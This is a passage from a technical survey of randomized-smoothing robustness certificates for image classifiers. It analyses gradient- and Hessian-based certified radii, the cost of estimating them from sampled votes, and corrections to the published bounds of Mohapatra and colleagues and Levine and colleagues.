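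Along a single direction, an exponential curve and a parabola can cross three times, at a < b < c. The worst-case classifier then has f = 1 below a and between b and c, and f = 0 elsewhere. The slab is the special case without the region below a. Among all classifiers with the same p and the same slope along δ, the slab has the most negative second derivative along δ. Measuring any less negative second derivative therefore rules out the slab and raises the bound.

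When p = 0.8 and the gradient and Hessian are both exactly zero, all directions are equivalent, and the three boundaries follow from three equations, one for each measurement. They are −0.67σ, −0.21σ and 1.85σ along the direction of the perturbation. Of the total error probability of 0.2, 0.168 lies just behind x and only 0.032 lies ahead of it, beyond the third boundary. The certified radius is 1.81σ, compared with 1.27σ from the gradient certificate and 0.84σ from p alone. The radius grows because knowing that the gradient is zero halves the error probability ahead of x, and knowing that the Hessian is also zero reduces it to about a sixth of the total.

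For some classifiers the gain is much larger. The trace of the Hessian, the sum of the second derivatives along all d coordinates, is

E[(‖ε‖²/σ² − d) f(x + ε)] / σ².

For a given p, the trace of the Hessian is lowest when f = 1 on the points nearest to x, which form a ball. No other classifier has both the same p and the same trace, so the Hessian identifies the disc classifier, and its certified radius rises from 1.27σ to the true 1.46σ. For the ball in 150,528 dimensions, the certified radius rises from 1.27σ to about 21σ. The second derivative in each direction is only about −0.001/σ² there, but the sum over all directions is the lowest possible for that p.

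So the second derivative does not share the gradient's weakness. But the ball is an extreme case. There is no particular reason to expect a trained network to reach the lowest possible trace, and the example also requires the trace to be exact.

### Estimating the Hessian from votes

The votes that give p also give an unbiased estimate of the Hessian, which is the average of (εεᵀ/σ² − I) f(x + ε) over the samples, divided by σ². This works well along one direction chosen in advance, where the standard error is at most 0.0045/σ² with N = 100,000. The trace is also easy to estimate, with a standard error of at most 1.7/σ² for ImageNet, compared with a true value of about −154/σ² for the ball.

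An l2 certificate, however, has to hold in every direction. The Hessian has 4.7 million distinct entries for CIFAR-10 and 11.3 billion for ImageNet. Suppose p = 0.8 and 80,000 of the 100,000 noisy ImageNet copies receive the top class. Those 80,000 noise vectors cannot span 150,528 dimensions, so the samples contain no information about at least 70,528 perpendicular directions. The estimated second derivative in those directions is −0.8/σ², which is below −0.484/σ², the lower bound for any smoothed classifier.

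The errors are large even for CIFAR-10, whose images have only 3,072 dimensions. If the true Hessian is zero, random-matrix theory predicts that the estimated curvature will range from about −0.28/σ² to 0.34/σ² across directions. Reducing these errors to about 0.05/σ² would take roughly 4 million samples per image for CIFAR-10 and 190 million for ImageNet. At the speed that Cohen and colleagues reported, sampling would take more than two days for each ImageNet image.

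### A limit for every certificate computed from votes

A better estimator could reduce these drawbacks, but no estimator can avoid a further limit. It applies to any procedure that takes 100,000 votes around x, outputs a radius, and is wrong with probability at most 0.001 for every possible base classifier, even if the procedure uses derivatives of arbitrarily high order.

Suppose we alter a base classifier so that it returns a rival class everywhere beyond a flat boundary at distance 5.2σ from x. The noise around x lands beyond this boundary with probability one in ten million, so in 99% of runs none of the 100,000 noisy copies does, and the procedure receives the same votes and outputs the same radius as before. But at points just past the boundary, more than half of the noise lands beyond it, so the altered classifier's smoothed label there is the rival class. The procedure can therefore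 output a radius above 5.2σ in at most 0.1% of runs for the altered classifier, and in at most 1.1% for the original.

The ball in 150,528 dimensions therefore loses most of its 21σ when the certificate has to rely on samples. A thousand times as many samples would raise the limit only from 5.2σ to 6.4σ.

The same argument applies to the l∞ norm. If the flat boundary is perpendicular to the direction (1, 1, …, 1), a change of 5.2σ/√d in every coordinate reaches it. A procedure based on votes can therefore output an l∞ radius above 5.2σ/√d (0.013σ for ImageNet) in at most 1.1% of runs. Exact derivatives of all orders would avoid the 1/√d shrinkage for some classifiers, as Mohapatra and colleagues say, but derivatives estimated from a feasible number of votes do not. Exceeding this limit requires either a larger σ, which reduces accuracy, or knowledge of the base classifier beyond its votes.

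## Certified regions that are not balls

The l2 radius is the distance the guarantee covers in its weakest direction, directly against the gradient of p. The gradient certificate extends further in other directions. This extra distance doesn't help against an attacker who can choose any direction within an l2 bound, but it does help when the attacker is bounded in another norm or can change only part of the input.

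### The guarantee in an arbitrary direction

Theorem 3 of Mohapatra and colleagues gives the lowest possible value of p(x + δ) for a perturbation δ in any direction. This value depends only on p, σ, the length r of the perturbation, the scaled gradient norm m, and the angle θ between δ and the gradient. The certified region is therefore symmetric around the line through x along the gradient. Initially, p falls fastest when the input moves directly against the gradient (θ = 180°) and rises when it moves with the gradient (θ = 0°).

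The derivation adds one dimension to the one for the slab. Let t be the displacement from x along δ, and let s be the displacement along the part of the gradient perpendicular to δ, both in units of σ. The scaled gradient has component m cos θ along t, m sin θ along s, and zero in the remaining d − 2 directions. By the generalized Neyman–Pearson lemma, the worst-case classifier has f = 1 where

L(t) < k₀ + k₁t + k₂s,

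where L(t) = exp(rt/σ − r²/(2σ²)) is again the ratio of the two noise densities. Unless δ lies exactly along the gradient's line, k₂ is positive, and the condition becomes s > −c(t), with

c(t) = (k₀ + k₁t − L(t)) / k₂.

The boundary between f = 1 and f = 0 is now a curved surface. At a given t, the noise lands on the side where f = 1 with probability Φ(c(t)), and the average of s·f there is φ(c(t)). Three equations fix the three constants:

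∫ Φ(c(t)) φ(t) dt = p,
∫ t Φ(c(t)) φ(t) dt = m cos θ,
∫ φ(c(t)) φ(t) dt = m sin θ.

The guarantee is then

p(x + δ) ≥ ∫ Φ(c(t)) φ(t − r/σ) dt.

The equation for p fixes the total vote and, on its own, would give the value-only certificate. The equation with cos θ fixes the balance of votes between the points ahead of x and those behind it along δ. The equation with sin θ requires an imbalance of votes perpendicular to δ, toward the gradient. A slab perpendicular to δ has no such imbalance, so this equation rules it out unless δ points along the gradient or directly against it.

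For p = 0.8, solving these equations gives the following safe distances, in units of σ:

| Gradient | Against the gradient | Perpendicular to it | Along it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Half the largest | 1.01 | 1.35 | 1.67 |
| 90% of the largest | 0.87 | 1.7 | 2.42 |
| Largest | 0.84 | unlimited | unlimited |

(For the entry 1.35, the boundary is approximately c(t) = 2.90 + 1.90t − 0.83e^(1.35t), which anyone can check against the three equations.)

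A larger gradient makes the certified region extend less far against the gradient and farther along the gradient and perpendicular to it. At the largest possible gradient, the l2 radius is no larger than that of the value-only certificate, but the region is at its largest and is unbounded. At zero gradient, the region is a ball 50% wider than the value-only ball. Whether a large gradient norm helps can therefore depend on the kind of certificate.

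The certified region grows slowly in directions perpendicular to the gradient until the gradient is close to its maximum. Raising the gradient from zero to half its maximum extends the perpendicular reach by only 6%, and at 90% of the maximum the reach is still about 1.7σ. The region becomes unlimited only at the maximum, where the half-space is the only classifier that fits the measurements. Slightly below the maximum, a classifier that fits the measurements can still make a small group of errors off to the side, which keeps the reach finite.

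### Convexity and the effect of the angle

Mohapatra and colleagues prove two properties of the region that make it enough to check a single direction for each norm. Checking every direction separately would be impossible in thousands of dimensions.

The certified region is convex, meaning that if two perturbations are certified, so is every perturbation on the straight line between them. For any perturbation, the worst-case classifier has f = 1 where a convex function, L, lies below a linear one, and this set is convex. Averaging a convex set's indicator over Gaussian noise gives a log-concave function, so the points where the vote exceeds one half also form a convex set. The certified region is the intersection of these sets over all the worst-case classifiers, so it is also convex.

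The reach also never grows as the direction turns away from the gradient. Since k₂ is positive, the worst-case classifier for a perturbation of length r at angle θ has its votes toward the gradient's side. If the angle increases slightly and the length stays the same, the perturbed input moves away from that side and gets a lower vote from the same classifier. That classifier still has the measured p and gradient, so the guaranteed vote at the new angle can be no higher than this lower vote. Each row of the table shows the effect, with the shortest distance on the left and the longest on the right.

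### Radii for other norms

The l1 norm of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. Its ball is a diamond with 2d corners, each of which changes a single coordinate. By convexity, certifying the corners certifies the whole diamond. By the angle property, the worst corner is the one that points most nearly against the gradient, which changes the coordinate with the largest partial derivative. Write ‖∇p‖∞ for the size of that derivative and ‖∇p‖₂ for the ordinary length of the gradient. The theorem then needs

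m cos θ = −σ‖∇p‖∞,
m sin θ = σ√(‖∇p‖₂² − ‖∇p‖∞²),

and the l1 radius is the distance at which the guaranteed vote reaches one half.

The l∞ ball is a cube with 2ᵈ corners, at which every coordinate changes by the same amount, up or down. In the worst corner, each coordinate moves against its own partial derivative. The slope there involves the sum of the absolute partial derivatives, ‖∇p‖₁:

m cos θ = −σ‖∇p‖₁/√d,

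with m sin θ again following from ‖∇p‖₂. If the vote reaches one half at l2 distance R in this direction, each coordinate has changed by R/√d, so the l∞ radius is R/√d. Mohapatra and colleagues omit this last division in their corollary. Their proof uses a direction of unit length, whose entries are all ±1/√d, and then gives R itself as the l∞ radius. For a 224 by 224 colour image, following the corollary literally would overstate the radius by a factor of 388. Elsewhere in the paper they include the factor when they relate the l∞ radius to the l2 radius.

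Sometimes an attacker can change only part of the input. Mohapatra and colleagues use the red channel of an image as their example. Let P∇p be the gradient with every entry outside the red channel set to zero. Among perturbations of the red channel, the one at the largest angle to the full gradient points against P∇p, so the l2 radius within the channel follows from

m cos θ = −σ‖P∇p‖₂.

The green and blue parts of the gradient still increase the certified radius for the red channel, through the term m sin θ. The value-only certificate gives the same l2 radius for the red channel as for the whole image, because its region is a ball.

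Mohapatra and colleagues give one formula for the l1, l2 and l∞ norms in any subspace. It is correct for l2. For l∞ it is missing a factor of the square root of the subspace's dimension, and as a result it can require the square root of a negative number. For l1 it holds when the subspace consists of whole coordinates, such as a colour channel, but not in general for subspaces tilted relative to the coordinate axes.

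In summary, the certificates need these norms of the gradient in addition to p:

| Perturbations | Norms needed |
|---|---|
| l2, all coordinates | ‖∇p‖₂ |
| l1, all coordinates | ‖∇p‖∞ and ‖∇p‖₂ |
| l∞, all coordinates | ‖∇p‖₁ and ‖∇p‖₂ |
| l2, one colour channel | ‖P∇p‖₂ and ‖∇p‖₂ |

None of them needs the full gradient vector, which makes sampling less demanding, although ‖∇p‖₁ remains very hard to estimate.

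The safe direction for an estimation error depends on the norm. For the l2 radius, the estimate of ‖∇p‖₂ must not be too small. For the l1 radius, the estimate of ‖∇p‖∞ must not be too small, but that of ‖∇p‖₂ must not be too large, because a large sideways component raises the guarantee. When the solution has a negative k₁, a lower slope along δ gives a higher guaranteed vote, so a low estimate of the slope is no longer safe. Mohapatra and colleagues then drop the slope equation and accept a weaker bound that is still valid.

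### The linear classifier

A linear base classifier shows the largest possible difference between the two certificates. Suppose f = 1 on one side of a flat boundary at distance D from x. Then p = Φ(D/σ), and the gradient points directly away from the boundary and has the largest norm possible for that p.

The value-only region is a ball of radius D that touches the boundary at one point. Everything else on the safe side of the boundary is equally safe, but p alone cannot show it. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the gradient certificate recovers the entire half-space. In the theorem, the exponential term in c(t) vanishes, so c is a straight line, and the integrals have a closed form:

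p(x + δ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + (r/σ) cos θ).

For angles up to 90°, the vote never falls below its starting value. For larger angles, it reaches one half at r = D/|cos θ|, where the perturbation meets the boundary.

The true radii of the linear classifier are D in l2, D/‖n‖∞ in l1 and D/‖n‖₁ in l∞, and the gradient certificate attains all of them. The value-only certificate gives D, D and D/√d. The gain therefore depends on how n spreads over the coordinates:

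- If n lies along one coordinate, the l1 radius does not improve, while the l∞ radius grows by a factor of √d, about 55 for CIFAR-10.
- If all entries of n have the same size, the l1 radius grows by √d and the l∞ radius does not improve.
- If the entries of n look like independent normal draws, the l1 radius for CIFAR-10 grows about 15-fold and the l∞ radius by 25%.

The l1 norm is more promising for images because, when the gradient's entries are normally distributed, the worst l1 perturbation is about 86° from the direction opposite the gradient, while the worst l∞ perturbation is only 37° from it. For perturbations limited to the red channel, the angle is about 55° if the gradient is divided equally among the three colours, which increases the radius of a linear classifier by a factor of √3.

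These factors are for a half-space, and neural networks are unlikely to come so close to the maximum gradient. At p = 0.8 and half the largest possible gradient, a gradient spread over many coordinates gives an l1 radius of about 1.35σ, which is still about 60% more than the 0.84σ from p alone. The corresponding gain in l2 is 20%. Sampling also limits the radius. The argument that no procedure with 100,000 votes can reliably certify more than 5.2σ also holds for l1, since the flat boundary in that argument can be perpendicular to a single coordinate axis. No such procedure could therefore reliably certify the 12.6σ that the 15-fold gain would give for a linear classifier at p = 0.8.

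### The l1 certificate against other kinds of noise

An l1 certificate does not have to use Gaussian noise. In 2020 the best results came from uniform noise, where each coordinate receives an independent random value between −λ and λ. If an attacker changes coordinate i by δᵢ, the ranges of the noisy values before and after the change overlap except for a fraction |δᵢ|/(2λ). Adding these fractions over all coordinates bounds the change in p by ‖δ‖₁/(2λ), so the label is safe within an l1 radius of

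2λ(p − ½).

Lee and colleagues proved this in 2019. Yang and colleagues argued in 2020 that uniform noise is the best additive noise for l1 and reported the leading results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Mohapatra and colleagues acknowledge that their l1 certified accuracy was below that of uniform noise. The radius formulas can give the opposite ranking. At p = 0.8, uniform noise with standard deviation σ has λ = √3σ and gives a radius of 1.04σ, while the gradient certificate gives at least about 1.27σ if no single coordinate dominates the gradient. But the 1.27σ figure requires exact gradient norms, and a network may not have the same p under both kinds of noise. Mohapatra and colleagues also stopped at σ = 1, while the uniform-noise experiments went up to 3.5, which favours uniform noise at large radii.

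In its defence, they argue that uniform noise does poorly in l2, whereas one Gaussian-smoothed classifier with the gradient certificate does reasonably well in several norms at once. The geometry supports this, since the largest l2 ball inside an l1 ball of radius R has radius R/√d. On CIFAR-10, an l1 radius of 4 therefore guarantees an l2 radius of only 0.07. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* later also aimed to certify several norms together, and likewise starts by observing that each norm generally has its own best noise distribution. The case for the gradient certificate in l1 is therefore strongest when the type of attack is unknown, because uniform noise was already the better choice in 2020 for a defender concerned only with l1.

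The best l1 certificates have since come from methods even less like Gaussian noise. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, replaced additive noise with random splitting. Their method draws a threshold between 0 and 2λ for each pixel. If the threshold falls between 0 and 1, it splits the pixel's range in two, and the method replaces the pixel's value with the midpoint of the part that contains it. Otherwise, the value becomes 1/2. Changing a pixel by δᵢ changes the classifier's input only if the threshold falls between the old and new values, which happens with probability |δᵢ|/(2λ). The change in p therefore has the same bound as under uniform noise, but the thresholds of different pixels no longer need to be independent.

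One random number can then determine all the thresholds. Image files store each pixel value at one of 256 levels, so this number has finitely many distinct settings, about 3,100 at the largest noise level tested. The method runs the classifier on all of them and obtains the exact vote shares, so the certificate has no failure probability and can use the true gap between the top two classes instead of requiring more than half of the vote. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi raised the best certified accuracy from 27% to 36% at l1 radius 4, and from 71% to 72% at radius 0.5. At the largest noise level, certification took 0.41 seconds per image instead of 13.4.

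Voracek and Hein (2023), in *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints*, increased the certified l1 radii further by using the fact that a valid image has pixel values between 0 and 1. A certificate can ignore adversarial examples outside this range because they are easy to detect. Their formulas require no change to the classifier or the noise. The strongest proved l1 certificates now come from this line of work, and none of it uses the gradient of p.

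*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports a much higher l1 figure, 81% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 3, against 29% for uniform noise. The 81% figure has a weaker guarantee. The method replaces the noisy votes with samples from an approximate distribution, built from a linearised version of the network. Its confidence bound covers the error of sampling from that distribution but not the error of the approximation, and its theory covers only Gaussian noise and the l2 norm. Its l1 comparison omits the splitting method and the box-constraint formulas.

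## Estimating the gradient norm from samples

The l2 gradient certificate needs an upper bound on the scaled gradient norm m that holds with high probability. The bound helps only if it is below φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), the cap on m that holds for every classifier. This cap is highest at p = 0.5, where it is about 0.40, so m² can never exceed 0.16. The limit on m² falls to 0.078 at p = 0.8 and 0.0007 at p = 0.99. An estimate of m² with an error larger than the limit at a given p does not improve the certificate.

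Both 2020 papers estimate m² from the votes, but their error bounds differ by a factor of about 1,000 at the same sample count. All calculations here use a total failure probability of α = 0.001, split equally between p and the gradient.

### Why backpropagation gives no bound

Averaging the network's gradients over the noisy copies does not estimate the gradient norm that the certificate needs. Backpropagation, the standard way to differentiate a neural network, gives the gradient of the network's output, but the certificate uses labels. Labels are constant except where they jump from one class to another, so their average gradient would be zero for every classifier. A gradient norm of zero gives the largest radius, so using this average would produce invalid certificates.

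For their attacks, Salman and colleagues backpropagate through the network, using its continuous class scores instead of its labels. A poor gradient estimate only weakens an attack, but a certificate needs a limit on the estimate's error. Levine and colleagues show why averaging slopes cannot provide that limit. Suppose one component of the slope of f is 2N with probability 1/(2N), and zero otherwise. Its mean is 1, but in about 61% of runs all N samples miss the steep region and their average is zero.

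A network whose scores are close to hard labels can easily behave like this. Suppose p = 0.8 and f rises from 0 to 1 across a flat layer whose thickness is a millionth of σ. Each noisy sample lands in the layer with a probability of 0.28 in a million, so 97% of runs with 100,000 samples would give m = 0, even though the true value is 0.28, the largest possible for this p.

Ruling this out requires a known limit on the slope of f, and the number of samples must grow in proportion to it. For ordinary deep networks, computing the tightest limit is NP-hard, and the computable limits are usually very large. A network designed to have a small slope would solve the problem, but Levine and colleagues say it would defeat the purpose of randomized smoothing, which works for any base classifier.

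The identity that multiplies each noise vector by its label avoids the problem because it doesn't use the slope of f. Both papers build on this identity.

### Why estimating every coordinate costs too much

Averaging the noise vectors that receive the top class estimates the whole gradient, one coordinate at a time. To bound the norm this way, we would bound the error in each coordinate and add up the squares, so the errors accumulate over d coordinates. All d bounds also have to hold at once, so each can fail with probability at most α/d.

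For CIFAR-10 and N = 100,000, the tail bound of Mohapatra and colleagues, described later in this section, gives an error bound of about 0.014 for each coordinate of σ∇p. Over 3,072 coordinates this adds up to an error of 0.78 in the norm, about twice the largest value the norm can have. For ImageNet the error in the norm is 6.1.

Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that this naive method needs 10 billion samples for CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion for ImageNet. They do not say what precision they assume, but by the same tail bound, that many samples would give the norm to within about 0.002. Allowing an error of 0.01 would reduce the requirement to about 600 million samples for CIFAR-10 and 37 billion for ImageNet. At the speed that Cohen and colleagues reported, a trillion samples would take 35 years for a single image.

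The certificate needs only the length of the gradient. Computing this directly from the average noise vector avoids bounding each coordinate, but it overestimates the length because random errors make a vector longer whatever their sign. At p = 0.8, these errors add about 0.8d/N to the estimate of m². For ImageNet with N = 100,000, that is about 1.2, while m² itself is at most 0.078. Overestimating m² is safe, but an error this large makes the estimate useless.

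### Dot products of paired noise vectors

Levine and colleagues remove this bias by multiplying two independent samples. Let ε and ε′ be independent noise vectors. The mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means, so

E[(ε f(x + ε)) · (ε′ f(x + ε′))] = σ²∇p · σ²∇p = σ²m².

We split the N samples into n = N/2 pairs. For each pair, we record the dot product ε · ε′ if both noisy copies get the top class, and zero otherwise. The average of these values, divided by σ², is an unbiased estimate of m². If p has a large gradient, the noise vectors that keep the top class tend to point partly in the same direction, so their dot products are slightly positive on average.

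The mean dot product is hard to estimate because it is small compared with the variation between pairs. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the dot product of two noise vectors is typically around 55σ² in size, positive or negative, while the mean we want to detect is at most 0.16σ². At p = 0.8, averaging 50,000 pairs still leaves a standard deviation of 0.20 in the estimate of m².

The error bound in their Theorem 2 comes from the tails of ε · ε′. A product of two normal variables has heavier tails than a normal variable, but they still fall off exponentially. Levine and colleagues bound these tails for the sum over d coordinates, show that replacing some of the dot products with zeros at most doubles the scale, and apply Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound for averages of such variables. With probability at least 1 − η,

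m² ≤ (average record)/σ² + 4√(d ln(1/η)/n).

This is the upper bound that the certificate requires. The theorem has a second formula for when dn is less than 2 ln(1/η), which is about 15 here, but no realistic sample is that small.

With η = 0.0005 and N = 100,000, the error term is 2.7 for CIFAR-10 and 19 for ImageNet, so the bound is uninformative about the gradient. The number of samples needed for a fixed error grows in proportion to d. Reducing the error term to 0.16 takes about 30 million samples for CIFAR-10 and 1.4 billion for ImageNet.

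Better constants would not be enough, because even if the estimate were exactly normally distributed, the bound would have to allow for about 3.3 standard deviations, which is 0.65 for CIFAR-10.

The estimation error matters even for tiny images. Levine and colleagues plot the certified radii after estimation for d = 49 and N = 100 million, and describe the loss as significant. Their formula gives an error of 0.011 in m² for these values. For p = 0.8 and a true gradient of zero, this error reduces the certified radius from 1.27σ to about 1.07σ, removing roughly half of the gain over the value-only radius. Because the error grows with d, they developed dipole smoothing, which does not use the gradient.

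### Dot products of two averages

Mohapatra and colleagues get much more out of the same samples by combining every noise vector in one half of the sample with every noise vector in the other half. For each noise vector ε, they compute

z = ε (f(x + ε) − ½).

Subtracting ½ leaves the mean unchanged at σ²∇p, because the noise averages to zero. It reduces the variance per coordinate from about pσ² to at most σ²/4, because every vector enters at half length instead of a fraction p entering at full length.

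Let X be the average of z over the first n = N/2 samples and Y the average over the other n. The dot product X · Y has the same mean, σ²m², as the records of Levine and colleagues. It equals the average of all n² dot products between a vector from the first half and a vector from the second. For n = 50,000, this average uses 2.5 billion pairs instead of 50,000, without running the network any more times.

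To see what the extra pairs achieve, write β = σ²∇p for the true mean, and let a and b be the random errors in X and Y. Then

X · Y = ‖β‖² + β · (a + b) + a · b.

The dimension enters through the last term. Each coordinate of a and b is about σ/(2√n) in size, so each product is about σ²/(4n), and adding d such products with random signs gives about √d σ²/(4n). The error therefore scales as √d/n, rather than √(d/n) as with separate pairs, so n needs to grow only as √d to keep the error fixed.

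Each noise vector appears in n of the n² pairs, so the pairs are not independent. But the products of their random errors are uncorrelated, so the variance shrinks as if the pairs were independent. The middle term, β · (a + b), involves only the errors along a single direction, so it doesn't depend on d.

A guarantee also requires a bound on the tails. Theorem 4 of Mohapatra and colleagues shows that z − β is sub-Gaussian with parameter

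k = σ²(1/4 + 3/√(8πe)) ≈ 0.613σ².

This means that in every direction, its tails obey the same exponential bound as those of a normal variable with variance k. For an average of n samples the parameter is k/n. Their Theorem 5 then bounds a · b and β · (a + b) separately, each with half of the failure probability available for the gradient. For two halves of equal size, and with α now standing for the gradient's share, the result simplifies to

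m ≤ e + √(X · Y/σ² + τ + e²), where
τ = 0.613 √(√2 d ln(2/α)) / n,
e = √(0.613 ln(2/α) / n).

The theorem also gives the lower bound on m that the l1 certificate needs. If X · Y/σ² exceeds τ, this bound is √(X · Y/σ² − τ + e²) − e.

Mohapatra and colleagues state these expressions as bounds on the norm of ∇p, but X and Y estimate σ²∇p. At σ = 0.25, implementing the published formulas would therefore underestimate the gradient norm by a factor of 16, and the certified radius could be too large.

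The CIFAR-10 experiments used N = 200,000, which gives τ = 0.0012 and e = 0.007. If the true gradient is zero and X · Y is close to zero, the bound is m ≤ 0.042, or 15% of the largest value possible at p = 0.8. With p estimated from the same votes, the certified radius is 1.17σ. The value-only certificate gives 0.83σ from these votes, and exact knowledge of p and the gradient would give 1.27σ, so the sampled estimates achieve most of the possible gain. The ImageNet experiments used N = 1,250,000, and the corresponding bound is m ≤ 0.039.

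### The two estimators compared

The table shows the error terms for m². For the estimator with two averages it shows τ, the part that depends on d.

| | CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | ImageNet (d = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, N = 100,000 | 2.7 | 19 |
| Two averages, N = 100,000 | 0.0023 | 0.016 |
| Pairs, N = 200,000 for CIFAR-10 and 1,250,000 for ImageNet | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| Two averages, same N | 0.0012 | 0.0013 |
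| Samples for an error of 0.01, pairs | 7.5 billion | 370 billion |
| Samples for an error of 0.01, two averages | 23,000 | 160,000 |

The other part of the error, e, adds about 0.01 to the bound on m at N = 100,000 and 0.02 at N = 23,000, whatever the dimension.

An ImageNet input has 49 times as many coordinates as a CIFAR-10 input, so reaching the same error takes 49 times as many samples with pairs and 7 times as many with two averages. At N = 100,000, using all the cross-pairs makes the error about 220 times smaller, and tighter constants reduce it by another factor of 5. Levine and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the other paper's estimator is tighter and that its sample count scales with √d.

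The better estimator is still slow. At the sampling speed Cohen and colleagues reported, 1,250,000 samples would take 23 minutes for one ImageNet image.

### A missing factor of 2, and very small inputs

The proof of the bound on a · b contains a mistake that makes τ slightly too small. The proof derives the tail bound from an upper bound on the mean of exp(λ a · b). For two independent normal variables ε and ε′ with variance σ², Levine and colleagues calculate that the mean of exp(λεε′) is exactly 1/√(1 − λ²σ⁴). The formula in the proof by Mohapatra and colleagues gives 1/√(1 − λ²σ⁴/2), which is smaller and so cannot be an upper bound. Correcting it raises τ by about 19%, from 0.0012 to 0.0014 for CIFAR-10.

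In practice the mistake should do little harm, because k is more than twice the true variance. When the gradient is zero, the actual standard deviation of the CIFAR-10 estimate is about 0.00014, so even the uncorrected τ allows for eight standard deviations.

Theorem 5 also requires the gradient's share of the failure probability to be at least 2e^(−d/16), a condition that fails for very small inputs. A share of 0.0005 meets it when d ≥ 133, which includes CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Levine and colleagues also tested 7 by 7 digit images, but at d = 49 the share would have to be at least 0.094, so the theorem as stated does not apply.

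The estimator itself still works at d = 49. The condition exists because the tail bound behind the theorem has two parts, and the theorem keeps only the part that is larger in high dimension. The other part gives

τ = 4 × 0.613 ln(2/α) / n,

which is 0.0004 for N = 100,000, with or without the correction for the missing factor. The bound of Levine and colleagues has an error of 0.35 for the same images. A fair test of the gradient certificate on small images would therefore use two averages with this second formula.

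### The price of splitting the failure probability

The same votes provide estimates of both p and the gradient. But the certificate is valid only if both bounds hold, so their failure probabilities must add up to at most α. Levine and colleagues allow each bound a failure probability of α/2.

Reducing the failure probability for p from 0.001 to 0.0005 shrinks the radius only slightly for most inputs. If the top class receives 80% of 200,000 votes, the radius shrinks by less than 0.001σ. The loss is largest for a unanimous vote. With N = 100,000, such a vote's radius falls from 3.81σ to 3.79σ, or by about 0.7%.

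The gradient certificate is worse than the value-only one whenever the upper bound on m is no lower than the cap φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). The gradient then adds nothing, and what remains is a value-only certificate with a lower bound on p. With pairs, this happens for every CIFAR-10 and ImageNet image at the usual sample counts. With two averages, it still happens in several situations:

- The true gradient is close to its maximum, so that the estimation error pushes the bound over the cap. For CIFAR-10 at p = 0.8 and N = 200,000, this affects gradients within about 4% of the maximum.
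- The value of p is so high that even a gradient of zero cannot help. With the sample counts of Mohapatra and colleagues, the limit is about p = 0.98 for both datasets, which corresponds to a value-only radius of about 2.1σ.
- The vote is barely above one half. With 50,500 of 100,000 votes, the value-only procedure certifies a tiny radius, but at a failure probability of 0.0005 the lower bound on p is below one half and the procedure abstains.

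More samples extend the range of p only slowly, because the bound on m for a zero gradient shrinks like 1/√N while the cap falls steeply as p approaches 1. For CIFAR-10, a zero gradient can help only after about 500,000 samples at p = 0.99, and about 31 million at p = 0.999. Mohapatra and colleagues likewise suspect that the width of their intervals is one reason their method improves mainly the smaller radii.

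Computing both certificates and reporting the larger one does not avoid the loss in radius. If the value-only certificate uses the full 0.001 and the gradient bound another 0.0005, the chance of a wrong certificate can reach 0.0015. An unequal split works better. With 0.0009 for p and 0.0001 for the gradient, the loss for a unanimous vote falls from 0.025σ to 0.004σ, and τ grows by only 9%. The procedure could also use the first 100 copies, which choose the candidate class, to decide whether to estimate the gradient. This is valid because those copies are independent of the votes used for the certificate.

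### The l-infinity and l1 norms of the gradient

Besides ‖∇p‖₂, the l1 certificate uses ‖∇p‖∞, the size of the largest partial derivative, which is cheap to estimate. Average z over all N samples and take the largest coordinate in absolute value. With probability at least 1 − α, the result divided by σ differs from σ‖∇p‖∞ by at most

√(2 × 0.613 ln(2d/α) / N).

The dimension appears only inside the logarithm, because the estimate needs only one bound for each coordinate and sign. With α = 0.0005 for this estimate, the error is 0.010 for CIFAR-10 with 200,000 samples and 0.0045 for ImageNet with 1,250,000. At equal N, the error is only 11% larger for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10. The l1 certificate needs the bounds on p, ‖∇p‖∞ and ‖∇p‖₂ to hold simultaneously, so the failure probability has to cover all three.

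The l∞ certificate uses ‖∇p‖₁, the sum of the absolute partial derivatives, and here the cost remains high. This sum is the largest value that the gradient's coordinates can add up to when we choose the sign of each one freely. Mohapatra and colleagues bound the error for all 2ᵈ choices of signs at once. The logarithm of 2ᵈ is proportional to d, so the saving that the logarithm gave for ‖∇p‖∞ disappears. The certificate uses the scaled quantity σ‖∇p‖₁/√d, and its error is at most

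√(2 × 0.613 (d ln 2 + ln(1/α)) / N).

The error is 0.11 for CIFAR-10 with 200,000 samples and 0.32 for ImageNet with 1,250,000 samples. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 26 million samples for CIFAR-10 and 1.3 billion for ImageNet.

A direct upper bound on ‖∇p‖₁ is also useful only if it is tighter than the one implied by ‖∇p‖₁/√d ≤ ‖∇p‖₂. Suppose that m = σ‖∇p‖₂ = 0.14 for a CIFAR-10 image and that the gradient's entries look like independent normal draws. Then σ‖∇p‖₁/√d is about 0.11, but its direct upper bound from 200,000 samples is more than 0.22, while the same samples give a bound of 0.15 on m. Even with the 4,000,000 samples that Mohapatra and colleagues used for their l∞ results on CIFAR-10, the direct bound is about 0.138, only slightly below the bound of 0.142 on m.

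Splitting the sample helps estimate the l2 norm but not the l1 norm. The square of a partial derivative is a product, so two independent measurements can be multiplied and their errors cancel on average. This doesn't work for an absolute value, which is not a product. Even when a coordinate's true derivative is zero, sampling noise makes its measured absolute value positive, and these errors add up over thousands of coordinates. Mohapatra and colleagues call estimating the l1 norm impractical and take the l∞ radius to be the l2 radius divided by √d.

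For attacks on only part of the input, such as the red channel, the same estimators apply to the corresponding coordinates of X and Y. The error terms then use the channel's dimension, d/3, which reduces τ by a factor of √3. The certificate still needs a lower bound on the norm of the full gradient, and that bound uses the full dimension d.

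## Using opposite noise vectors instead of the gradient

Estimating the gradient norm takes more samples as d grows, so Levine and colleagues use a different measurement to avoid this. A small gradient increases the certified radius because it is evidence that the errors are spread around x, but it is not the only possible evidence.

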